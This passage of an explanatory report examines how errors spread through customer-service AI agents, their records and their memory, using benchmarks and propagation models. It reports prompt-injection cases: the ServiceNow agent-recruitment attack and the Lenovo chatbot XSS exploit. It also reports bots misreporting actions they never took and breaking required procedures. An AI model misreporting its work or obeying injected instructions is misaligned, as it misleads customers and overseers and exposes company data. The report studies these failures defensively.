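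*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites much larger figures from other work, with an error amplification of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents with a coordinator. It defines amplification as the team's chance of failure divided by a single agent's. In its mathematical model, each of n agents handles a separate part of the task and makes an error with probability p. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the result, the amplification A is:

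A = [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / p

Five agents that each make an error 5% of the time would fail as a team 22.6% of the time, so A, the team's failure rate divided by a single agent's error rate, is about 4.5. If a coordinator caught three-quarters of the errors, the team would fail about 6.1% of the time, and A would fall to 1.2.

Under this formula, A cannot exceed the number of agents, so an amplification of 17.2 would require at least 18 agents. The cited figures may use another definition, and they do not reliably indicate how much risk a four-agent service desk adds.

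A coordinator also needs independent answers to compare. If the specialist, the payments agent and the reviewer all work from "Order 4818", their answers will agree even if that number is wrong, and the coordinator will find no contradiction. It is more likely to catch the error if one of them reads the photo again or asks the customer for the number.

### When one agent recruits another

Agents that can ask each other for help may also pass on an attacker's instructions. The security company AppOmni found such a weakness in Now Assist, the generative AI system on ServiceNow's business platform (The Hacker News, 2025). A prompt injection in data read by one agent could lead that agent to recruit another, which could have more privileges than the first (TechRadar, *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*).

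The agents could then copy sensitive company data, change records or give the attacker greater access. AppOmni says this could happen even with the platform's protection features switched on. The company's head of research described this as expected behaviour under certain default settings rather than a bug in the AI.

Companies can therefore fix the problem mostly by changing settings. AppOmni recommends that they have people supervise the agents, disable the option that lets agents override this supervision, and separate agents with different duties so that they can't recruit each other freely. It also recommends monitoring the agents, and it sells a product for this.

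The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue hosted by MIT, lists the finding as risk research rather than an incident, so it isn't evidence that anyone attacked a real company this way. ServiceNow patched a separate vulnerability in its AI agents that AppOmni had found, and CyberScoop reports that ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited it before then. Companies that installed that patch would still need to check which of their agents can recruit others.

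## How errors end up in records and memory

After the agents in the kettle example refund order 4818 instead of 4813, the company's database lists a refund and a damaged kettle on a stranger's account. The entry has the same format as one from an employee who had held the broken kettle. The database may log which program wrote the entry and when, but probably not that glare had blurred a digit of the order number.

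Staff and other programs then rely on the entry without seeing where it came from. If the stranger's kettle stops working, a bot may turn her away because the company has already refunded that order. The next monthly report counts one more kettle broken in transit. An evaluator that checks claims against order records will accept a claim that matches a false entry. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes the same problem in an agent's memory, where the agent assumes whatever it stored is accurate.

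### Entries on the wrong account and duplicate entries

A valid entry on the wrong account is hard to spot. Suppose a customer sends a photo to claim a refund for a broken kettle, and the bot refunds a stranger's order, number 4818, instead. The order exists, the amount matches the price and the payment went through. The customer will probably complain that her refund never came, but the stranger may not report hers. If the company then pays the customer, it has paid twice for one broken kettle, and nothing in the database links the two payments.

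A bot can issue a duplicate refund if the connection drops after the payment program sends the first refund but before the bot receives the confirmation. The missing confirmation looks the same as a failed payment, so the bot tries again. Both refunds are valid entries, and the customer's account looks the same as if she had returned two kettles.

### When the bot's words and actions don't match

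*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 voice bots in the role of Riley, a card support agent for an invented bank. Riley can look up customers, find a card by its last four digits, change its status, order a replacement and update the delivery. Each bot took the same 100 calls three times, for a total of 3,300 calls, each with its own database. A language model judged each call using the conversation and a log of every tool call and its result.

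The bots completed 65.8% of simple calls, which typically needed an identity check and at most one change to a card. They completed 52.2% of complex calls, which involved several dependent steps, more than one card or a change to the database partway through. Every bot did worst on the complex calls.

The researchers then reviewed the judge's explanations for 1,290 failed requirements. They found at least 27 clear mismatches between what a bot told the caller and what it had done, across 10 of the 11 bots. In 14 of these, no tool call supported the bot's claim, and in four a tool had returned a result that contradicted it. In the other nine, the bot announced something too early or misdescribed the state of the account. One bot told a caller that it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but it had only ordered the new one.

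That is less than one mismatch per 100 calls, but the true number is probably higher. Only seven of the 27 came from requirements that directly tested whether the bot described the account truthfully. The other 20 appeared only in the judge's explanations of different failures. The researchers also had no human verdicts to compare with the judge's, and they all work for Veris AI, the company that runs the test platform.

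When a bot announces an action, such as a cancellation, but never takes it, the database shows no trace of the request. The false claim can still reach the records if another agent summarises the call and lists the cancellation as done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can relay claims from subagents (agents working under it) without verifying them.

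Other kinds of agents also make false claims about their work. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, 679 reports (10.3%) involved an agent misrepresenting its own actions. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites a review of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of episodes of misaligned behaviour. Both percentages are shares of known problems, so they don't measure how often agents make false claims overall.

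A bot can also take an action and not report it, as GPT-5.2 did with its late refusal. Something similar may happen if an honest customer's call drops just after the bot sends a refund. When she calls back, the next bot may pay her again if it doesn't check for earlier payments.

### Callers who wrongly think the bot succeeded

*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test from the same group, VAmoS Energy. Simulated customers call an electricity company with two to four requests about bills and payments, sometimes angrily or with a television on in the background. The researchers deliberately chose difficult combinations of requests. They tested 14 voice systems and counted 3,798 calls, after excluding 402 affected by faults in the test. Completion rates ranged from 17.3% to 44.7%.

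The test's software prevents the bot from making entries in the wrong account. Once a caller passes the identity check, every later tool call applies to her account, and the bot can't supply a different account number. The tools also refuse to open any account before the check, which helps explain why the bots respected this restriction in 99.0% of calls. They made exactly the right account changes in only 54.8% of calls. A duplicate payment, a missing payment or a payment for the wrong amount would fail this requirement.

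The simulated caller judged that its request had been met in 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of these (54.2%) had failed. A caller who hears "your payment is recorded" can't see whether the bot recorded it, or for how much. Some of the failed calls may have left the records correct, because a bot could also fail by leaving out a figure the caller had asked for. Even so, a company can't assume that its records are right just because a customer is satisfied.

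In three of the 100 tasks, every bot failed although the records were accurate. The caller had missed an instalment under a payment arrangement, which the company recorded separately from its bills. The main account tool showed nothing overdue on the bills, and the bots repeated this without checking the arrangement. If a bot had saved "nothing overdue" as a note, it would have turned a correct reading of one record into a false statement about the whole account.

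### The right result by a forbidden route

Riley's instructions require an offer to freeze a lost or stolen card before replacing it. The bots passed only one of 33 calls when the caller insisted on a replacement without the freeze, and 13 of 33 when an impatient caller tried to skip the offer. Even when a bot failed, the database could still show the replacement the caller wanted.

Some bots broke the rules without changing any record. They refused to act for a caller who had failed the identity check but gave away information that could help that caller pass it. When callers tried to find out which detail was wrong, the bots handled 13 of 33 calls correctly.

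*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents reach the right result in the wrong way. In one example, two agents file the same dispute about an unauthorised bank transaction. Under a US rule, a bank that requires written confirmation of a spoken complaint must tell the customer so and give her the address. Only one agent does this. The two dispute records are identical, but one customer doesn't know she has to write to the bank.

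In one test, seven models each attempted 120 tasks in banking, telecoms, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. Of the 840 runs, 69.3% reached the right result, but only 13.8% also followed the required process, so about four in five apparent successes broke a rule. The gap was widest in banking, where 94.3% of runs reached the right result and 5.7% also followed the process.

A run failed if it broke any requirement, however minor. In 329 of the 466 non-compliant successes, the only check that rejected the run was a language model acting as judge. The judge's verdict was right on 88.3% of the 120 runs that an expert reviewed, and 95.4% of the violations it found in them were real. But the researchers had used those runs to develop the judge, and the reviewers were software engineers, not lawyers. The 55.5% therefore measures how often agents broke the test's rules, and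 some of those failures may not be breaches of the law.

In the main test, the agent drafted the action, and the surrounding software submitted it only after the customer had confirmed the details. GPT-5.4 passed both checks in 20.8% of those runs, compared with 18.3% when it could submit directly, excluding the checks that applied only to direct submission. That difference could easily be chance. Asking the customer to confirm a draft can protect the details in the record, but it doesn't supply a notice the agent forgot to give.

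### What the transcript and the database each miss

| Error | Transcript | Final database | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid entry on the wrong account | An ordinary refund conversation | A valid refund | The original photo or call recording |
| Duplicate after a retry | One refund | Two valid refunds | The log of tool calls |
| Action announced but never taken | An apparent success | No change | The transcript and the log together |
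| Action taken but not reported | No mention of it, or a refusal | A valid change | The transcript and the log together |
| Right result by a forbidden route | Perhaps a missing or late notice | The correct result | The order of messages and tool calls, compared with the policy |
| False note that a later bot retrieves | A reply that relies on the note | A note in the usual format | The source of the note |

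Unlike testers, a company that handles real calls has no correct version of the database to compare with, so it has to look for contradictions between its own sources, such as a promise in the transcript with no matching tool call.

The log has gaps too. Meyer and colleagues recommend adding a direct check of the database after each call, because their judge relied on the results the tools returned. In VAmoS Energy, missing tool results and events in the wrong order caused some of the incorrect verdicts. Even a complete log of the kettle refund would show a correct look-up of order 4818, and only the photo would show that the customer had ordered something else.

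### Documents that a model edits again and again

Companies also keep information in documents such as price lists, policies and case summaries. When a model updates one of these, it may write out the whole file again, including parts nobody asked it to change.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much models damage the documents they edit, using pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. A perfect model would recover the original ledger. The researchers tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, chaining ten such pairs for a total of 20 edits.

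The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4, lost an average of 25% of the content by the end. Across all 19 models, the average loss was 50%. These percentages come from a similarity score for each type of document, which gives more weight to changes that matter. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, but writing 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect it.

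About 80% of the damage came suddenly, from a few pairs of edits that each caused a loss of at least 10 points, while others left the document nearly perfect. Over 20 edits, 38% of Gemini's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had at least one such loss. Someone who checks a document after only the first few edits could easily conclude that the model is safe to leave unsupervised. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a reader might notice, while the strongest models more often kept an item but got it wrong.

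All four models in that comparison did worse, by 6 points on average, when they had tools to read and write files and run code, although the researchers used a basic harness and a better one might change the result. Document length had a larger effect. GPT-5.4 kept 91.4% of the shortest documents and 59.9% of those ten times as long. Models did far worse at editing images, and the best one scored about 30% after 20 edits.

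For service bots, these results are most relevant to case summaries that the bot rewrites after every conversation. They have little relevance to tool calls that change only one field. Models are also improving quickly at this task. GPT-4o scored 14.7%, while GPT-5.4, which is 16 months newer, scored 71.5%.

### False entries in an agent's memory

Some bots keep notes about each customer between conversations. Their memory systems extract facts from a conversation, update the ones that have changed and retrieve them later. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tests these steps separately, using long invented conversations for which the correct memories are known.

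In some conversations, the assistant mentioned something false about the user, who neither confirmed nor corrected it. For example, the assistant might refer to the wrong friend, and the user might carry on talking. The memory system should have ignored such remarks, but it often stored them.

| Memory system | Correct facts stored | Assistant's false remarks stored | Updates missed |
|---|---|---|---|
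| Memobase | 14.6% | 19.2% | 94.3% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 48.2% | 82.5% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 43.2% | 74.0% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 55.1% | 37.5% |

The systems that stored fewer false remarks also stored fewer facts overall, so they weren't necessarily better at telling true remarks from false ones. Missed updates are also a problem, because a parcel can go to the wrong place if the system still has an old address. GPT-4o did the scoring, and the makers may have improved these products since.

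A bot can keep a false memory after the error stops appearing in its replies. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 conversations of 15 turns and put one false fact into the assistant's third reply. They compared each with a version in which that reply was correct. With one small model, the error appeared in 58% more of the next replies than in the correct version, but only 4% more after 12 turns, when the conversation had usually moved on to something else. Traces of the error lasted longer in the stored memory, and a direct question could still make the bot repeat it.

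How long the error lasted depended on how the system stored its notes. It gradually disappeared when the system rewrote a single running summary after each turn, but the false entry remained when the system saved every exchange separately.

Rewriting memories doesn't reliably fix errors, though. *KEEPER* (2026) describes how an incorrect claim can carry over from one version of a memory to the next. Rewriting can also lose true facts. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) found that omissions were the most common error when agents condensed their memories, and even its own method omitted something important in 8.08% of updates.

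Xiao and colleagues also tried to remove the error shortly after introducing it. Restoring the correct conversation but leaving the false memory removed 27.5% of the remaining effect. Restoring the memory alone removed 70.2%, and restoring both removed 98.3%. They tested one small model and used only conversations in which the error had definitely entered the memory, so the study doesn't show how often errors get stored. The results suggest that correcting a bot during a conversation won't be enough if the false memory stays in storage.

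Adding a correct note may not be enough. In *MemTrace*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 13 memory set-ups. They found that when these failed, the right information was available to retrieve ten times as often as it was missing. A bot with both the old and new addresses in its memory could therefore still use the old one.

### A stored reply that ran on a support worker's screen

A stored reply can do harm even if nobody believes it. Lena, a customer-service chatbot on the website of the computer maker Lenovo, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how the outlet's researchers got the bot to include hidden code in a reply.

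Lenovo's server saved the reply in the conversation history without removing the code. The attacker could then ask for a human agent. When a support worker opened the chat, the worker's browser loaded the saved reply and ran the code, which sent the worker's session cookies to the attacker. Session cookies show a website that someone has already logged in. With them, an attacker might have entered the support system as that worker and read other customers' chats.

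The researchers found the flaw on 22 July 2025 and told Lenovo the same day. Lenovo acknowledged the report on 6 August and had mitigated the flaw by 18 August, according to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot*. CPO Magazine's *Researchers Able to Abuse Lenovo’s “People-Pleasing” AI Chatbot* notes that it is unclear whether anyone exploited the flaw before then.

Lenovo told Cybernews that it had taken corrective action but didn't describe the fix. The researchers recommend removing code from a chatbot's replies both before the server stores them and before a browser displays them. Cleaning only new replies would leave any harmful ones already saved on the server, and their code could run when a support worker next opened the chat.

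## How error propagation is modelled

Models of error propagation can estimate how many of the thousands of returns a company handles each week will leave a false entry in its records, and where a check would prevent the most false entries. Some models only multiply a few probabilities, while others measure how each agent responds to a deliberately introduced error. The estimates depend heavily on the models' assumptions.

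### Independent steps and repeated runs

The simplest model assumes that an agent gets each step right with the same probability p, that its mistakes are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the case. Its chance of completing a case of n steps is then:

P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would fail slightly more than half of all 69-step cases.

The formula is a useful baseline, but it usually overestimates how often cases fail. Agents often detect that a click had no effect and try again, so many mistakes don't cause a case to fail. Mistakes also tend to cluster, since one misread page can cause errors in several later steps. Clustered mistakes spoil fewer cases than the same number of mistakes spread across separate runs.

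Testers can apply the same reasoning to repeated attempts at a whole case. *τ-bench* (2024), a simulated customer-service test, introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same case, averaged over the cases. If the agent succeeds in m of r runs, the estimate for that case is:

pass^k = C(m, k) / C(r, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from the m successful ones. Eight successes in ten runs give a pass^2 of 28/45, or 62%. By contrast, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That measure suits programming, where a tester can discard failed attempts, but it doesn't suit customer service, where a bot can't take back a refund it has already paid. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench as well suited to measuring reliability because its failures are realistic, such as breaking a policy or leaving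 a transaction unfinished.

If every task were equally difficult, pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, would equal its single-attempt success rate raised to the power k. Measured values are much higher. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's shop tasks on one attempt and had a pass^8 of 25%, compared with the 2% expected under equal difficulty. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested newer models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of attempts and had a pass^20 of 46.9%, compared with an expected 0.002% or so.

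Astra therefore seems to complete nearly half the tasks almost every time and to fail most attempts at the rest. Kimi-K3 was far less predictable. It completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%. A company that can recognise the kinds of case Astra usually fails could send them to its staff. With Kimi-K3, it would have to expect an occasional failure on almost any case.

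### Why the risk per step can appear to fall

Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a continuous version of the independent-steps model. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, an agent has a half-life h, and its chance of completing a task of length t is:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Ord described the evidence for a constant risk as "merely suggestive". It came from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do and defines a task's length as the time a person would need. Under a constant risk, the tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about three times shorter than those it completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that they were four to six times shorter.

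One possible reason is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) reports that Ord later came to this view, but proves that such success curves cannot establish it, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve.

Suppose half of all returns have clear photos and a 1% risk of failure at every step, while the other half have blurred photos and a 20% risk. The average risk at the first step is 10.5%. After ten steps, most of the blurred cases have failed, so the average risk among the remaining cases is 3%, even though the risk for each individual case hasn't changed.

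Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations because they show how much the tasks differ in difficulty. When Zhao applied this method to METR's older data, the results for five leading models were evidence against a constant or falling average risk. Results from the newer data varied with how METR had obtained the human times. The method also assumes that a long task behaves like a longer version of a short one, which these data can't confirm. For a returns bot, a low failure rate at the last stage is therefore weak evidence that the last stage is safe.

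### Errors that the stages add and catch

A more realistic model of the returns bot lets its stages catch errors as well as make them. Let e be the chance that a case is already wrong when it reaches a stage. The stage catches an existing error with probability c and introduces an error into a correct case with probability q. The chance that the case is wrong when it leaves is:

new e = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)q

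Here e(1 − c) represents the errors that get through, and (1 − e)q represents the new ones. The model counts a case as either right or wrong, however many mistakes it contains. It also assumes that every caught error is corrected, that checks raise no false alarms, and that a stage can't catch the error it has just made.

As an invented example, suppose the bot misreads 3% of labels at stage one, and each of the other four stages introduces an error into 1% of correct cases. With no checks, 6.8% of cases end wrong. Now add a check at stage two that catches 80% of existing errors. After that stage, the chance of an error is:

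0.03 × 0.2 + 0.97 × 0.01 = 1.57%

The remaining stages raise this to 4.5%. The same check at stage five leaves 2.1% of cases wrong, because it can also catch errors from stages two, three and four. But the bot pays the refund at stage four, so the table shows wrong payments separately.

| Where the check is | Cases wrong when the bot pays | Cases wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 5.9% | 6.8% |
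| Stage 2, before the order look-up | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| Stage 4, before payment | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| Stage 5, before the note | 5.9% | 2.1% |
| Stage 5, but catching only 20% of errors | 5.9% | 5.6% |

The late check produces the most accurate records but prevents no wrong payments. In 10,000 returns, the bot would pay 588 wrong refunds with the late check and 353 with the early one. In this example, the best place for a single check is just before the bot does something hard to reverse.

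The last row sets c at only 0.2, which could happen if the evaluator tends to make the same mistakes as the image reader. The check then removes little more than one percentage point of the original 6.8%. A single value of c also may not show which errors get through. If the late check missed every misread label but still caught 80% of the other errors, 4.5% of cases would end wrong, and most of those would be refunds on the wrong order.

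### Whether an old error is as easy to catch as a new one

In the returns-bot calculation, a check has the same chance of success wherever it runs. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested this assumption with four agents that produced financial reports. One extracted figures from company filings, one calculated changes and ratios, one wrote the text and one reviewed it. The researchers altered 346 of the extracted figures, and a program compared the numbers in the agents' work with the correct ones at each handoff.

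The program flagged 75.4% of the errors at the first handoff, 51.7% at the second and 10.7% at the third. A wrong cost is easy to compare with the filing, but the error is harder to recognise after an agent has turned it into a percentage or a sentence about rising costs. GPT-4o, which had to judge the figures without the correct values, also detected a smaller share of the errors in the last agent's work (50.9%) than in the first agent's (72.0%).

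Singh and Pawar multiply the shares that the three checks missed to predict how many errors would survive:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

The measured figure was 16.2%. The paper attributes the gap to changes in format, such as a different way of writing the same amount. The checks also caught many of the same errors. Independent checks would together have flagged about 89% of the errors, but these flagged 76.9%, barely more than the first check alone. Repeating the same check at several stages is therefore much less useful than the multiplication suggests.

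With no checks, 60.7% of the errors survived, so some disappeared on their own. With one check at the end, 58.4% survived. Comparing early checks with this final one exaggerates the benefit of checking early, because no agent came after the final check to act on its findings. A check on the returns bot's final note could at least correct the note.

The catch rate also depends on whether agents use the evidence they have. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The original error typically entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Even when a problem was flagged, no response removed the error.

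These percentages can't serve as estimates of c because the sample contained only failed runs, and runs in which an agent caught its error would often have succeeded. Another limitation is that a language model did the labelling. But the results suggest that many agents could catch more errors with the information they already have.

### Errors that spread like an infection

In the stage model, each case moves in one direction. Agents in a group may instead exchange messages for several rounds, so an agent can receive the same false claim from several others, or get its own claim back. *From Spark to Fire* models the false claim as an infection.

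Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim, meaning that it states the claim or relies on it. The connection matrix A has a 1 in row i and column j if agent i reads agent j's messages. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim passes it to each reader with probability β and drops it with probability δ, perhaps because it checked a source.

The chance that agent j does not infect agent i in a given round is 1 − βsⱼ. If these chances are independent, agent i avoids infection with a probability equal to their product over all the agents it reads. Its chance of holding the claim in the next round is therefore:

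new sᵢ = (1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)]

At the beginning, all these probabilities are small. The factor 1 − sᵢ is then close to 1, and the expression in square brackets is close to β times the sum of the sⱼ. For the whole group, this gives:

new s ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA]s

I is the identity matrix, which leaves s unchanged. Repeated multiplication by the matrix in brackets eventually makes s grow or shrink by a constant factor, 1 − δ + βρ(A). The spectral radius, ρ(A), is the size of the largest eigenvalue of A and measures how strongly the connections feed a claim back into the group. The claim grows if the factor is greater than 1, which means:

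βρ(A) > δ

The value of ρ(A) is 2 when one hub agent exchanges messages with four others, and 4 when all five agents read one another. A claim can therefore spread through the denser group even if each message is only half as convincing as it would need to be in the hub network.

### How well the infection model fits

To estimate β and δ, the researchers gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword and counted how many agents repeated it exactly over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each topology. The radii below follow from the connections the researchers describe.

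| Who reads whom | β | δ | ρ(A) | Agents infected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone exchanges messages with a hub | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98.2% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92.0% |
| Chain with random backward links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1 or more, if any links were added | 82.3% |

The model's curves were typically within 3 to 7 percentage points of the measurements, but the researchers had adjusted two values to match only four points on each curve. They also started every agent in the model at the same level of infection, although only one had received the codeword. The fit is therefore weak evidence that the model gets the route of infection right. On logs of attacks with meaningful false claims, the typical error rose to about 17 percentage points.

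The researchers then planted an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions and ran six widely used agent frameworks. In five of them, every agent adopted the false claim. In the sixth, LangChain, 89.2% did. Including a reviewer in some of the groups didn't reliably stop the spread. But an agent has good reason to trust its own instructions, so a dubious claim from a customer might not spread as easily.

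In groups with a hub, a claim that started at the hub reached every agent in both LangGraph and CrewAI. When it started with an ordinary worker, or leaf, the infection rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. Both rates are below 25%, which would be one infected agent out of four, so the seeded worker may often have ignored the claim or never had a turn. At a service desk, a mistake by the agent that coordinates the others probably deserves more attention than the same mistake by a specialist.

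### A filter for messages between agents

*From Spark to Fire* also tests a filter meant to lower β and raise δ. The filter splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. If a claim matches, the filter passes it on. If it contradicts a confirmed claim, the filter blocks the message and returns it to the sender to be rewritten. The filter treats all other claims as uncertain, and can forward them with a warning, check only those from influential agents, or check them all.

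| Method | Runs in which the final result avoided infection | Runs with a usable, uninfected result | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Filter, forwards uncertain claims | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Filter, checks influential agents | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Filter, checks all uncertain claims | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, gives a rough idea of cost. Checking all uncertain claims used nearly three times as many tokens as forwarding them, for an improvement of five percentage points.

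According to the abstract, the filter prevented final infection in at least 89% of runs, but that is the average for its weakest mode, which stopped only 58.3% of one type of attack in LangGraph. Blocking was essential, because with detection but no blocking, only 3.1% of runs avoided infection, compared with 2.2% without a filter.

The filter probably would not have stopped the refund on order 4818, because that number belongs to a real order and contradicts nothing the agents have confirmed.

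### Why a one-way chain breaks the growth rule

If errors grow only when βρ(A) > δ, they shouldn't grow in a one-way chain, which has no loops and therefore has a spectral radius ρ(A) of zero. Yet the codeword reached 92.0% of the agents in the chain.

The paper's appendix rules out a hidden loop as the explanation. It defines the chain as five agents joined by four forward links. Its two chain frameworks also pass information only forward. LangChain's agents run once in a fixed order, while later agents in MetaGPT can read the work of several earlier ones. Both frameworks have a spectral radius of zero, but the false notice infected 89.2% of LangChain's agents and all of MetaGPT's.

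The rule fails because it describes growth over many rounds, and an error needs only four handoffs to cross a five-agent chain. With β at 0.92, the chance that it survives all four on the first pass is 0.92⁴, or about 72%. If the agents slowly dropped the false claim afterward, it would eventually disappear, as the rule predicts, but only after the payments agent had sent the money.

The rule looks even less useful for this purpose with backward links. A single backward link raises the spectral radius from 0 to 1, which changes the rule's prediction from decline to growth. But in the codeword test, the chain with random backward links ended with fewer infected agents than the one-way chain.

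The rule also failed to reflect the effect of the filter. In LangGraph, the strictest mode lowered β from 0.42 to 0.04 and the final share of infected agents from 80% to 4%. But the fitted value of δ was zero, so the rule would predict growth for any positive β. The error was spreading too slowly to matter before the run ended. *From Spark to Fire* describes the rule as a heuristic and not a calibrated prediction of risk. For a short workflow, the number of handoffs and the chance that an error passes each one are more informative.

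### Measuring how each agent responds

The infection model uses one β for the whole group, even though a careful reviewer and a careless summariser would respond differently to the same mistake. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents REPA, a method that measures each agent separately.

The researchers run the same question twice, once normally and once with a planted error. Another language model, the observer, compares the two runs and scores how much each agent's input and output changed. It gives separate scores, from 0 to 1, for factual errors, hallucinations, departures from the source and irrelevant content. These scores measure changes in content, whereas λ tracks whether a component's output serves an attacker's goal.

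REPA then estimates two matrices for each agent. Matrix A describes how changes in earlier messages affect the agent's input. (It isn't the connection matrix from the infection model.) Matrix M describes how changes in the input affect the output:

input change = A × changes in the messages received

output change = M × input change

In a chain of three agents, an original change z produces this predicted change in the final answer:

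final change = M₃A₃M₂A₂M₁A₁z

With only one kind of error, each matrix could be a single number. Suppose a change of 0.6 reaches the triage agent, the triage agent passes on 90% of it, and the specialist passes on half of what it receives. The change in the specialist's answer would be 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.27. If the workflow has several branches, REPA adds the contributions from every path.

REPA treats each turn as a separate step, even when the same agent takes several turns. A loop becomes a longer chain with a definite end, so the method doesn't need a rule about long-term growth and also works for one-way workflows.

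Yu and colleagues tested six workflows with three Qwen models, mainly on questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. They estimated the matrices from one set of questions and used them to predict the results on another. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order is right, was 0.83 to 0.85. Direct regression, which predicts the final change from the original one without following it through the agents, averaged a correlation of 0.47.

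REPA improved the predicted amounts much less than the rankings. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for direct regression. A wider test with ten sets of questions showed the same difference between rankings and amounts. For photosynthesis, the rank correlation was 0.82, but the average error was 0.39. A company could reasonably use REPA to decide which workflow or starting point to examine first, but not to forecast how many refunds will go wrong.

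Some of REPA's advantage may come from having information about where the error entered. Its matrices distinguish an error that every agent receives from one that reaches a single agent, while the direct regression pools the two. Planted factual errors lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average when every agent received them, but by only about 2 to 4 points when one agent did. A fairer comparison would give both methods this information.

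The observer may also have influenced the results. In the prediction tests, the researchers described the planted error to it and told it not to treat the description as evidence, so it wasn't fully blind to what they expected. Their later comparison of the observer with other models used a different scoring method and doesn't settle whether this affected the results.

A related method helps find the agent where a problem began by taking the decline in each agent's work and subtracting the part that earlier agents can explain. When researchers disabled an agent, this method identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for measuring only how much each agent's work had changed. Restoring one agent chosen this way raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the undamaged system's 32%. However, a disabled agent produces an obvious placeholder, and a plausible but wrong order number would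 be much harder to trace.

### Images, tools and harm

None of these tests used photographs. In the returns bot, glare on a photo could raise q for the image reader and lower c for an evaluator that looks at the same photo. An average q and an average c would not show this connection, so researchers would need to measure both on the same photos, ranging from clear to badly blurred.

The models also track only what agents write and omit what their tool calls return or change. After a refund goes to the wrong account, every agent might drop the false claim while the money stays there. δ describes how agents recover from the claim, but not how the company gets the money back.

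The models also leave out harm, so a misspelled greeting and a refund to a stranger each count as one error. A company could add harm by multiplying the chance of each kind of error by its cost, but it would also have to estimate how much of the damage it could undo. In the example of 10,000 returns, the late check finds about 470 of the 588 wrong refunds after the bot has paid them, while the early check prevents 235 wrong refunds from being paid. If every wrong refund costs the same, the late check saves more money only if the company recovers more than half of the refunds it finds.

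## What failures do to customers' trust, and who is liable

The cost of a wrong refund to the company also depends on how its customers react. Suppose the bot pays a stranger but tells the customer with the broken kettle that her refund is on its way. She may believe it, buy another kettle and wait for money that never arrives. Or she may discover the mistake and refuse to use the bot again, or stop buying from the shop.

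A warm, confident manner may persuade a customer to give the bot another chance, but it may also make her more likely to accept its next wrong answer.

Customers often can't tell that an answer is wrong when they get it. In the simulated calls to an electricity company, more than half of those the caller considered successful had failed. *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of an online shop's bot overstating the size of a phone's screen and offering a discount that has expired. The customer will discover the expired discount at the checkout, but may not notice the smaller screen until after paying for the phone, if ever.

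### Whether an apology or a person restores trust

Chen and colleagues tested how people react when they notice such mistakes. In two experiments, with 236 and 364 participants, a scripted chatbot gave product information with a high or low level of error. A human agent then stepped in to help some of the participants.

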